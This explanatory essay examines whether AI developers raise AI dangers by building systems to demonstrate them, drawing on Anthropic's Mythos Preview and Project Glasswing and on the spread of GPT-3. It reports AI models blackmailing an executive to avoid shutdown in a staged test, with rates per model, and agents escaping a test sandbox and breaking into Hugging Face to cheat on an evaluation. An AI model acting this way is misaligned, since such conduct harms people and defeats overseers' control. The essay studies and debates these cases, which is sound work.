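# Does building AI to warn of its dangers increase them?

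## What it means to warn about AI by building it

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) also say that the technology could cause a catastrophe. One reason they give for building it anyway is that people discount dangers they have only read about, so a careful developer should build powerful systems, find out what they can do, and show everyone else. Critics reply that this adds to the danger, because a developer who proves that an AI system can do something alarming shows competitors that it is possible and gives them a reason to hurry. They add that the system then exists whether or not anyone heeds the warning. Both sides are making claims about cause and effect, which can be true or false whatever one thinks of the companies.

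### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, is the clearest example of warning about AI by building it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that he saw a decent chance that much stronger action against AI risk would eventually be necessary, but that this would depend on better evidence of imminent danger than anyone then had.

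On 24 February Anthropic gave its own staff an early version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on testing the model. Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the general public. The same report calls it alarming that the world seems on course to develop superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry.

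On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview with safeguards added. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards sufficient. A day after the release, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding regulation, using Mythos Preview as its main evidence. He wrote that the model "proves beyond doubt" that AI models have become tools of national and global strategic consequence. He added that Anthropic had already seen in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day produce biological weapons able to threaten millions.

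Mythos Preview demonstrated a narrower danger than the one Amodei warned of. It showed that a general-purpose model could, by Anthropic's account, beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, but not that AI could kill millions. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the company's threshold for helping people create novel biological or chemical weapons, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Amodei's step from hacking to biology is a forecast, which the demonstration supports only indirectly, by showing that a dangerous skill can arise as a by-product of general ones. Anthropic attributes the model's hacking ability to its strength in coding and reasoning.

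### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Mythos Preview was one in April 2026, and a model loses the label as stronger ones appear.

A *demonstration* uses a working system to show that an AI danger is real, rather than arguing that it is. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement that accompanied its model Mythos Preview, describes a flaw the model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Nobody had to trust Anthropic's reasoning, because OpenBSD's maintainers could check the flaw themselves, and they fixed it.

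A *staged test* is a scenario that researchers build to see whether an existing model will behave dangerously. The system card lists one that checks for destructive or reckless actions in an imitation of the computer systems a model would use in real work.

*Restricted release* means giving a model only to selected users because of its dangerous capabilities. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. In June 2026, Anthropic opened the project to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

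The *counterfactual* is what would have happened if the developer had not built or shown the system. Suppose Anthropic had never trained Mythos Preview. Another company's model might have found the OpenBSD flaw a few months later, a criminal might have found it, or it might have gone undiscovered for another decade. How much good or harm to attribute to Anthropic depends on which of these would have happened, and nobody can observe that.

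### Three separate acts

Talk of building AI to warn about it conflates three acts that can be done separately: training a more capable model, testing an existing model for dangerous behaviour, and publicising the result. Anthropic once kept them separate. According to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude only when the gap between its model and the best public systems had narrowed.

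Training a model creates hazards even if nobody outside the company ever hears of it. A finished model consists of its weights, the numbers that training sets, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. A model can also do damage inside the company that made it. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic held a 24-hour review, its first of that kind, to gain some assurance that the model would not harm internal systems. An Anthropic spokesperson said in November 2026 that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. A stronger model also helps its makers build the next one. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its own codebase, according to a company figure reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*.

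Testing a model adds less danger than building one, because the model already exists, and outsiders can do some of the testing. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview to government organisations and other external testers. But tests are also dangerous. To find the limits of what a model can do, testers often use a version without safeguards. And in the summer of 2026, a test rather than a product caused harm. OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on their evaluation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) took the incident as a warning of what a more capable swarm of agents could do.

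Publicising a danger spreads knowledge about it, but the developer can choose how much to reveal. For many of the flaws that were still unpatched in April, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that will let it prove later that it had the details without revealing them now. The hashes kept attackers from learning where those flaws were, but could not hide from rival developers that a general-purpose model could find them.

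How much danger a warning adds depends on why the company trained the model. If it would have trained the model anyway, for revenue, the warning adds only the dangers of testing and publicity, which may be small. If it trained the model to demonstrate the dangers of AI, the warning also adds the dangers of training. Anthropic's case is mixed. In 2023 it said that safety research on frontier systems was a major reason it existed. By June 2026 investors reportedly valued it at $965 billion, and it had filed to sell shares to the public.

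### The objection and the reply

Stated as a causal argument, the objection runs:

1. When a developer shows that an AI system can do something dangerous, other developers learn that the thing is possible and worth attempting.
2. Rivals who see themselves falling behind hurry, and cut short the work that would make their own systems safe.
3. A demonstration needs a working system, and once that system exists people can steal or misuse it, or it can cause harm without anyone intending it.
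4. The people whose action would reduce the danger may not believe the warning, since it comes from a company that sells the product.
5. Therefore a demonstration can add more danger than it removes.

Imitation, haste and the system itself are separate routes to harm, and the objection holds even if only one of them is real and large. Disbelief creates no danger, but it shrinks the benefit that was supposed to outweigh those harms. The argument concludes only that building AI to warn of its dangers can increase them. To show that it does, a critic needs some idea of how large these effects are, as well as evidence that they exist.

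The defenders' reply has the same form:

1. Governments, companies and the public act on dangers that they can see much more readily than on dangers that somebody describes to them.
2. Only strong systems can make the most serious dangers visible.
3. Strong systems are coming anyway, some of them from developers who would take less care.
4. Therefore a careful developer who builds such a system early, and shows what it can do, reduces the danger overall.

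Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have asserted all three premises. In June 2026, Amodei recalled how hard it had been to convince most policymakers while AI still looked like an ordinary technology. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that if future large models turned out to be very dangerous, it expected that only large models could provide compelling evidence of this. When it announced Project Glasswing, the company predicted that other developers, perhaps less committed to safety, would soon have the same capabilities.

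The builders accept that building AI can increase its dangers. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that it had to avoid letting safety-motivated research speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that a company can do more to pull others towards better practices if it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy on balance, and that people can make the risks of AI very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts more than he argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The two camps therefore disagree mostly about how much the strategy accelerates AI and how much protection it provides in return.

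Two of the defenders' premises prove less than they first appear to. Take the claim that only strong systems can show the danger. In September 2026 Amodei explained why a slowdown in 2023 would have been pointless: the models of that time could not deceive or hack to any serious degree, and studying them for such risks would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models, he went on, are an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong. If so, the premise is a good defence of having built them and a poor reason to build anything stronger now, because researchers can learn a great deal by testing the models they have. (Amodei himself was arguing for a slower pace.)

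The reply rests mainly on the claim that strong systems are coming anyway, but that claim reduces both the harm and the benefit of building one as a warning. If rivals would have matched Mythos Preview within months, then Anthropic brought the danger forward by only those months, but somebody else's model would also have provided the proof a few months later. The remaining comparison is between what defenders and legislators did with the extra months and what rivals did with them. Another developer, had it come first, may also have told nobody.

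### Hypocrisy and harm

People often accuse companies that build AI while warning about it of hypocrisy, which is a different objection from saying that their building increases the danger. In June 2026 The Next Web contrasted warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI with the new models and confidential stock-market filings that the two companies had recently produced. It suggested that the companies were either building fast and warning loudly in the hope of rules that would bind everyone, or warning because it was an easy way to protect their reputations. Knowing which explanation is right would tell us little about whether the building made the world more dangerous.

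A developer can believe its own warnings about AI and still do harm by building it. *Το άδηλο μέλλον της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης και οι προειδοποιήσεις των δημιουργών της*, madata.gr's Greek summary of a *Washington Post* story that drew on court documents, reports that Amodei wrote in a 2022 internal memo that developing AI with general human-level abilities had a 20% to 30% chance of ending in disaster or permanently halting human progress. Because he gave this estimate in private, it is decent evidence that he means what he says in public, but it doesn't show whether rivals trained their models faster because Anthropic trained its own.

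An insincere developer can still give a correct warning. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview purely to impress customers, the flaw in OpenBSD would have been just as real and the fix just as useful. But motive affects whether the audience believes the warning, and it helps predict whether a company will hold back when doing so is expensive.

### The position in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026 the leading developers were warning about AI while building it, and several of their senior people wanted a slower pace. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that racing ahead at all costs seemed absurd given the stakes, three days after his company released its GPT-6 Astra model. On 24 November Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported alarm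 inside both companies, citing more than two dozen sources. Some insiders wanted training to stop altogether, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Anthropic had released two more models on 9 November and begun trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical personal newsletter. On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation to pace AI development. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. He still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. A day later Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier,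 Part 2"*, welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but asked for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, which Amodei had ruled out.

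## How a demonstration is meant to reduce the danger

The case for building AI to warn of its dangers is that a developer can build a powerful system or get access to one, find a danger in it, show that danger to other people, change what they believe, and so bring about a measure that protects somebody. The strongest version of this argument holds even if the developer is unwise or insincere, as long as the danger is real, people can see it in the system before it does serious harm, and the audience would act if convinced.

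### What each step needs

The system must be strong enough to be dangerous, and the demonstrator must have it before careless or hostile people have a similar one. The demonstrator can use a model that somebody else trained.

To find a danger, researchers need tests that bring it out, and how much a test proves depends on the kind of danger. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK government's AI Security Institute, separates an AI system's *capability* (its ability to do something) from its *propensity* (its tendency to try). One success proves a capability, such as breaking into a web browser. To establish a propensity, researchers have to know how often the model behaves that way and whether the test conditions resemble those in which people will use the model.

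The developer then has to show the danger to outsiders who have no particular reason to trust it. Ideally, they can check the evidence themselves. But complete instructions for an attack are as easy to use as they are to check, so the developer has to withhold some details, which outsiders must take on trust.

A demonstration persuades people to act on the danger only if disbelief was what stopped them. A minister who thinks AI is overhyped may reconsider when a model finds a serious flaw in her own department's software. But one who already thinks AI is dangerous, and mainly fears that another country will get it first, may decide that her own country should go faster.

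Finally, somebody with authority has to act, and they need a remedy that works and enough time and staff to carry it out. A demonstration can help to find the remedy. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that much stronger government action would need better evidence, and enough specific knowledge of the danger to write rules with a chance of addressing it. A model that finds flaws in browsers points to specific tests that a regulator could require and software that needs repair, whereas the general argument that AI might one day help attackers gives a legislator little to regulate.

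A demonstration protects people only if every step succeeds, but its downsides begin with the first step. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the system exists and each of the four remaining steps has an 80% chance of succeeding if the previous one did. The chance that the demonstration protects anyone is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The other 59% of the time, the developer has built the system without making anyone safer. Real cases are less all-or-nothing, since a warning that doesn't lead a government to act may still lead a company to fix its software.

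### Anthropic's plan of 2023

Anthropic set out its own version of the case in March 2023, in *Core views on AI safety*. It gave four reasons for doing safety research on large models:

- Many of the most serious problems might arise only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a person judge the answer.
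- The models that worry researchers most do not exist yet, so researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow.
- Only large models could supply compelling evidence that large models are dangerous.

Only the point about evidence concerns warning anyone. The others are reasons to do research and would hold even if Anthropic kept its results to itself. Anthropic stated the point about evidence as an expectation and hardly argued for it. It is plausible for some dangers, because nobody could use a weak model to prove that AI can find flaws that experts have missed for decades. It is doubtful for others, as Anthropic's later experiments suggest.

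The same document describes what Anthropic would do with the evidence. Anthropic said that making advanced AI safe might turn out to be fairly easy, hard but achievable with great effort, or essentially impossible. In the last case, its role would be to show that safety techniques could not prevent catastrophe and to "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could stop anyone from developing dangerous AI. If the problem were only nearly impossible, the company might instead work on safety research and on halting AI progress in the meantime.

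Anthropic partly acknowledged a difficulty with this plan. It warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, and that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot. If so, decisive evidence may not appear until a system that can do the damage exists. A developer would then have to either build the system it wanted to warn against or raise the alarm on weaker evidence. Anthropic's answer in 2023 was to act as though the worst case might be true until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. Taken seriously, that rule supports stopping before anyone has a conclusive demonstration.

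Anthropic admitted that safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but it also worried that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. It generally did not publish work on making AI more capable, and it aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities (even without publication)". So the company already regarded showing what a model could do as a possible source of harm. It called this a balancing act and gave no rule for deciding when a demonstration would be worth the risk.

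### The blackmail exercise

In 2025 Anthropic ran a demonstration with models that companies had already built for other purposes. In the test, a model played Alex, an agent that managed email at a fictional company and had instructions to promote American interests. The model learned from the emails that Kyle Johnson, the new head of technology, was having an affair and was about to shut it down and replace it with a system that had different goals. In many runs, the model wrote to Johnson and threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the replacement.

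Anthropic tried this on 16 models, from companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, with 100 runs each. It then ran a version that kept the threat of replacement but took away the clash of goals: the model had no assigned goal, and its replacement would serve the same purposes. The share of runs that ended in blackmail varied a great deal between models and between the two versions:

| Model | Threat and clash of goals | Threat only |
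|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the clash of goals, no model blackmailed anyone, so the blackmail depended on identifiable pressures. It was not limited to the newest model, since Claude Sonnet 3.6, which is older than Claude Opus 4, resorted to blackmail in 87% of runs with both pressures.

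A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the demonstration was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about AI pursuing goals that its makers did not intend (quoted in Willison 2026). A researcher with this aim can keep adjusting the scenario until a vivid example appears, but doing so would bias a study of how often AI systems misbehave.

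Working with Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's researchers steered the models towards harmful behaviour by repeatedly rewriting the prompts. They added hints that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Johnson's likely successors agreed with him. This made blackmail the obvious way for the model to protect its goal. Anthropic disclosed these changes and added that putting the affair and the shutdown so close together may have inclined the models to use every detail the story supplied. It knew of no such behaviour in real use and did not expect it to be common.

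In a wider critique of research on scheming AI, Summerfield and colleagues argue that results like these are weak evidence of how models tend to behave, because nobody knows whether the models would do the same in a less contrived setting. They compare a model to an actor, whose convincing performance as a gangster on stage does not show how he will behave at home. They also ask whether such tests show a model pursuing its own goals or merely following the researchers' instructions.

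They are right that the 96% is not a forecast, but their objection is weaker as an explanation of everything the models did. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs even when it had no assigned goal. When the researchers added direct instructions, including one not to use people's personal affairs as leverage, the rate with both pressures fell from 96% to 37%. A policymaker could fairly conclude that a written prohibition does not make an AI agent safe to trust with sensitive information. That conclusion is much narrower than the claim that AI systems blackmail people, but it is relevant to any company deciding whether to give an agent access to its email.

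Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to state, before acting, whether it was in a test. Across 500 runs, the model used blackmail in 55.1% of those where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. So the exercise may understate how often the model would use blackmail in a real situation. But Anthropic warned that a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produces its answers, so the comparison is weak evidence.

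Much of this detail did not reach the public. Nolan (2025) stated at the top of the story that the test was fictional, but the headline, *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, omitted this. Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* quotes Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, as saying that every model "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to". In Anthropic's published scenarios, the researchers had given the models access to the emails and documents. The exercise was meant to cause alarm, but Atkins was alarmed partly by unauthorized access that had not happened.

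The same broadcast carried the opposite reaction from David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and so the sort of person the study was meant to reach. Sacks called it irresponsible and said that its makers had needed more than 200 versions of the prompt to get their headline, and that a year later nobody had seen the behaviour "in the wild". Anthropic's account confirms the repeated rewriting, but not his number. The agents that broke into Hugging Face don't contradict his second claim, since they were trying to cheat on an evaluation, not to avoid replacement. He went too far in saying that blackmail was the only logical result of the set-up, since GPT-4o avoided it in 85% of runs. Still, the features that made the example vivid also made it easy for him to dismiss.

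The exercise led to one protective measure, which required no action by policymakers. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic reported in May 2026 that it had fixed the behaviour in Claude, though this is the company's claim about its own models. A staged test can bring this kind of benefit whether or not anyone publicises the result.

### Does showing persuade better than telling?

The team member's remark explains the purpose of the blackmail exercise but doesn't show that it worked. A survey experiment could test that. Researchers would randomly assign legislators or voters to read an argument that AI agents may act against their users, the same argument together with the blackmail results, or neither. Participants would then say whether they supported a particular rule, such as compulsory testing, and answer again some weeks later. A fourth group should read the argument and the results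 and also learn how the blackmail scenario was tuned, because Sacks's reaction suggests that this knowledge could undo or even reverse the effect.

Neither the blackmail report nor Anthropic's accounts of Project Glasswing include an experiment testing whether showing people a danger persuades them more than telling them about it. They count what models did and how many software flaws people found, but not how many people changed their minds. Anthropic's evidence that showing is more persuasive is its own experience with policymakers. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that many of them were more open to taking action. He may well be right, but policymakers had also watched AI products improve and spread, so his observation can't isolate the effect of a demonstration.

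Lawmakers did act before Mythos Preview existed. In 2025, by Amodei's account, Anthropic helped to pass laws in California and New York that require AI developers to be more open about their safety procedures. Amodei says those laws suited a time when the risks were still unclear, and that clearer risks now justify binding rules. If he is right, argument and modest evidence were enough to get disclosure, and a dramatic demonstration is worth having only if it leads to something stronger than disclosure. The laws don't clearly show what argument alone can achieve, though, because the blackmail results were already public by the end of that year.

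### Mythos Preview and the repair of software

Claude Mythos Preview came closer than the blackmail exercise to completing all five steps, because many of the people Anthropic warned could act on the warning themselves. Anthropic restricted access to the model in April 2026 so that defenders could start work before similar abilities spread. Its launch partners included the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software (software whose code anyone may read and reuse). Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

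The flaws were better evidence than the blackmail rates. One had been in FFmpeg, a tool that many programs use to handle video, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Nobody could complain that Anthropic had arranged the circumstances, because people were already using the software. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted the case for giving the software industry time to prepare.

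Experts disagreed about how much the new model added. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it instead of releasing details. In its first progress report on the project, in May 2026, Anthropic conceded that many generally available models could already find large numbers of flaws, but said they could not find the most sophisticated ones or exploit flaws as effectively. Outside testing supports the point about exploitation. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage cyberattacks. So a weaker model could probably have shown that old software was full of undiscovered flaws, but it took a stronger one to show how quickly an attacker could now use them.

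Companies that control their own software responded quickly. By late May the project's partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, released more than five times its usual number of patches in one update. For these firms, demonstration led almost directly to protection because they had the code, the staff, a commercial reason to act, and the model that found the flaws.

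The progress report describes banks mainly as users of Mythos Preview. Anthropic says the model helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. The bank avoided a loss by using the model against ordinary fraud rather than by acting on a warning about AI.

Open-source software fared worse. In Anthropic's scans of more than 1,000 projects, the model had flagged 6,202 flaws it estimated to be high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real, of which 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had told maintainers, many of them volunteers, about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. Some of the delay was normal, because maintainers customarily have 90 days to fix a reported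 flaw and most of the reports were newer than that. But several maintainers said they were badly short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

The backlog was still there in late summer. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, went through Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months after the launch. Of the 26,153 findings the company claimed, 2,736 had reached the ledger and 202 were marked as fixed. Anthropic's own dashboard gave a higher figure of 421 fixed, which Garrity could not reconcile with the ledger. On either figure, maintainers had fixed less than 2% of what Anthropic said it had found. Garrity also found that Claude exaggerated the severity of flaws. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers called only 51.3% high or critical. Garrity works for VulnCheck,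 which sells information about software flaws, but anyone can check his count against the ledger.

The maintainers were already convinced, but they needed people to check reports and write fixes, and only the $4 million of Anthropic's two contributions could pay for people. Customers who could work on their own code moved much faster, even with a weaker model. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool for businesses, they used the generally available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says that Project Glasswing also spurred many organisations outside it to check their software with models that anyone can buy. If so, this effect of the demonstration may be larger than that of the repairs Mythos Preview made possible directly, but the company gives no figure for it.

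### What governments did

Some official responses concerned Mythos Preview itself. The UK institute tested it. According to the April announcement, US officials discussed its offensive and defensive abilities with Anthropic. In May the company said it would work with the US and allied governments to extend access to more organisations. These contacts gave governments better information and may have helped some defenders, but they put no new obligation on any AI developer.

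Amodei claimed in June that Mythos Preview proved AI's national and global strategic importance, and he asked for a binding system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Independent testers would examine the largest models for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Anthropic published a matching legislative proposal. This is the clearest case of someone citing the demonstration as a reason for binding rules, but it is a request, and it comes from the company that gave the demonstration.

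Proving that AI is strategically important can also work against restraint, because governments that would regulate a dangerous product will compete for a strategic one. Anthropic itself wrote, when it announced the restricted release, that the new abilities were another reason for the US and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI. An official could accept everything that Mythos Preview showed and conclude that American companies should build faster.

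Other measures followed the demonstration without any clear link to it. In the same June essay, Amodei welcomed an executive order from the Trump administration as a small step towards a greater government role in AI, but he did not say that Mythos Preview had prompted it. By August, Sacks, the administration's best-known AI adviser, was arguing against further steps. Fortune (2026) reported that he had repeated his charge of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic used fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily meet.

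On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, signed a White House accord under which the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary. Because it also followed the attack on Hugging Face and a public appeal by Amodei for a slower pace, we can't tell from its timing whether Mythos Preview contributed to it. Companies may also have signed to head off stricter rules.

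Meanwhile, Trump refused to slow AI down. In another September report, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, the Associated Press covered his promise alongside warnings from the heads of AI companies. A lack of demonstrations is a poor explanation for his refusal, because by then the US government had discussed Mythos Preview with its maker, a swarm of AI agents had broken into a real company, and several leading developers had asked for restraint. Mozilla could repair Firefox without anyone's permission, but binding limits on AI developers require a government willing to impose them.

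## How a demonstration helps others build the same thing

Anthropic meant its announcement of Mythos Preview for software companies and governments, but its competitors could read it too. A developer that warns the public can't keep its evidence from others who can build a similar system. Evidence that convinces a minister is also useful to them, though how much it helps depends on what they already knew.

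### Idea hazards and attention hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues the ways true information can cause harm. The most familiar is a *data hazard*, which comes from specific data such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from spreading a general idea without such details. Bostrom writes that the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs. Merely showing that a bomb is possible can also make others more likely to succeed in building one.

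Proof that something is possible helps others build it because uncertainty stops people from trying. Suppose a project would cost $100 million and be worth $300 million if it worked, and a company's managers give it a 25% chance of working. The expected return is $75 million, so they turn it down. Then a competitor shows that the thing works. The managers now put their chance of success at 60%, which raises the expected return to $180 million, and they go ahead even though nobody has told them how to build it.

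An *attention hazard* is a risk that comes from drawing attention to ideas or data that people already know. Somebody who wants to do harm must work out which of many possible methods would be effective. Bostrom points out that if public discussion concentrates on defence against viruses, an attacker may conclude that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives or chemicals. Defenders' conclusions become more useful to an attacker as the defenders get better at identifying their worst weaknesses.

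A warning backed by a working system can create both hazards even if the developer publishes no method. Competitors could learn from Anthropic's announcement that a general-purpose model could find and exploit flaws that experts had missed for decades. They could also learn roughly how to build such a model, because Anthropic attributed the ability to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning. US officials wanted to discuss this skill and a major bank had signed up to use it, which could lead other developers to work on it rather than on something else. Anthropic's hashes of unpatched flaws protected only against the data hazard.

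An earlier warning shows how hard it is to describe a danger without giving readers the idea behind it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety report published in March 2023, describes a tester who connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the scientific literature, checking suppliers' catalogues and planning chemical synthesis. The tester used this set-up to find compounds that resembled a given one and were on sale, though the supplier asked for a university or laboratory address. OpenAI chose a harmless leukaemia drug as the starting point, but noted that the same approach could find alternatives to dangerous compounds. The report therefore gave readers the idea of combining a language model with chemistry tools to look for a poison, even though it contained no recipe for one.

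Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. Restricted release has a milder form of this problem, because a company that withholds a model over its dangerous abilities is also telling others that those abilities are real.

The idea hazard is much greater when a developer demonstrates a dangerous capability than when it demonstrates a bad tendency. No company wants to sell a model that blackmails its users, so Anthropic's blackmail exercise gave other developers almost nothing to copy and mostly showed them a fault to look for in their own products. But the ability to find flaws in software is worth a lot of money to security firms, armies and criminals.

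Bostrom listed these hazards but deliberately did not assess how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. To judge that, we have to look at what other developers did after earlier AI models appeared. OpenAI did not release GPT-3 or ChatGPT chiefly as a warning, but competitors can learn from a capable model whatever its maker's reason for showing it.

### How models like GPT-3 spread

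OpenAI published its language model GPT-3 in May 2020. Researcher Ben Cottier studied how similar models spread over the next two years. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, the 2022 summary of his study, reports that DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, had a better model called Gopher after seven months. The first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3 took 23 months. Meta published it in May 2022 as OPT-175B and let researchers apply for the weights. The only other attempt to copy GPT-3 that Cottier knew of, by an independent collective called EleutherAI, failed.

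Meta's copy was much cheaper than the original, by Cottier's estimates:

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Computing cost including experiments and failures | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Better chips account for much of the saving, and published research and free software account for some of the rest. OpenAI had kept its training software to itself, but engineers elsewhere worked out how to train very large models efficiently and published their code. Meta used one such tool, Megatron-LM, which originated at the chip-maker Nvidia. So a developer that withholds its method may only delay its competitors until others reconstruct and publish the missing parts.

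Most would-be builders lacked computing power above all, and secondarily engineers who knew how to train models of this size. Rethink Priorities found that DeepMind and Google's own AI laboratories already had both. They seemed to be held back because they had not realised how useful such models were, or how predictably they improved with size. They were like the suitably prepared developers in Bostrom's example. Knowing that GPT-3 worked helped them much more than it helped EleutherAI, which believed in the idea but could not get enough chips. If that pattern holds, a demonstration most helps the demonstrator's closest rivals.

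In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier (2022) ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that sped up its imitators, ahead of donated computing power and free software. OpenAI released a deliberately dull paper on 28 May 2020 without the usual blog post, and Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% or 2% of their eventual peak until 11 July. Cottier explains that interest rose sharply only after people with access to the model began posting examples of what it could do. The most popular posts showed GPT-3 writing working computer code.

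This is good evidence for the defenders' premise that people respond more to seeing a system work than to reading about it. It also counts against their strategy, because a demonstration that persuades the public will probably, for the same reasons, persuade people deciding which models to build.

How much time did GPT-3 save its competitors? Cottier's best guess is that knowing about it sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% confidence interval of one to 18 months. He started by asking when people in the field would have expected a model that used as much computing power in training. The average trend in computing power pointed to a date 25 months after GPT-3 actually appeared. A version of the trend that allowed for unusually expensive models pointed to two months after. One researcher's remark suggested about 12 months. Cottier gave these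 estimates weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

He then lowered the figure to six, partly because a former Google engineer had told him that GPT-3 was impressive as engineering but not surprising. He widened the range because he knew almost nothing about DeepMind's and Google's plans at the time. He chose the weights by his own judgement, and a fifth of the starting estimate is based on an offhand comment. The result is compatible with GPT-3 having saved its rivals anywhere from almost no time to a year and a half.

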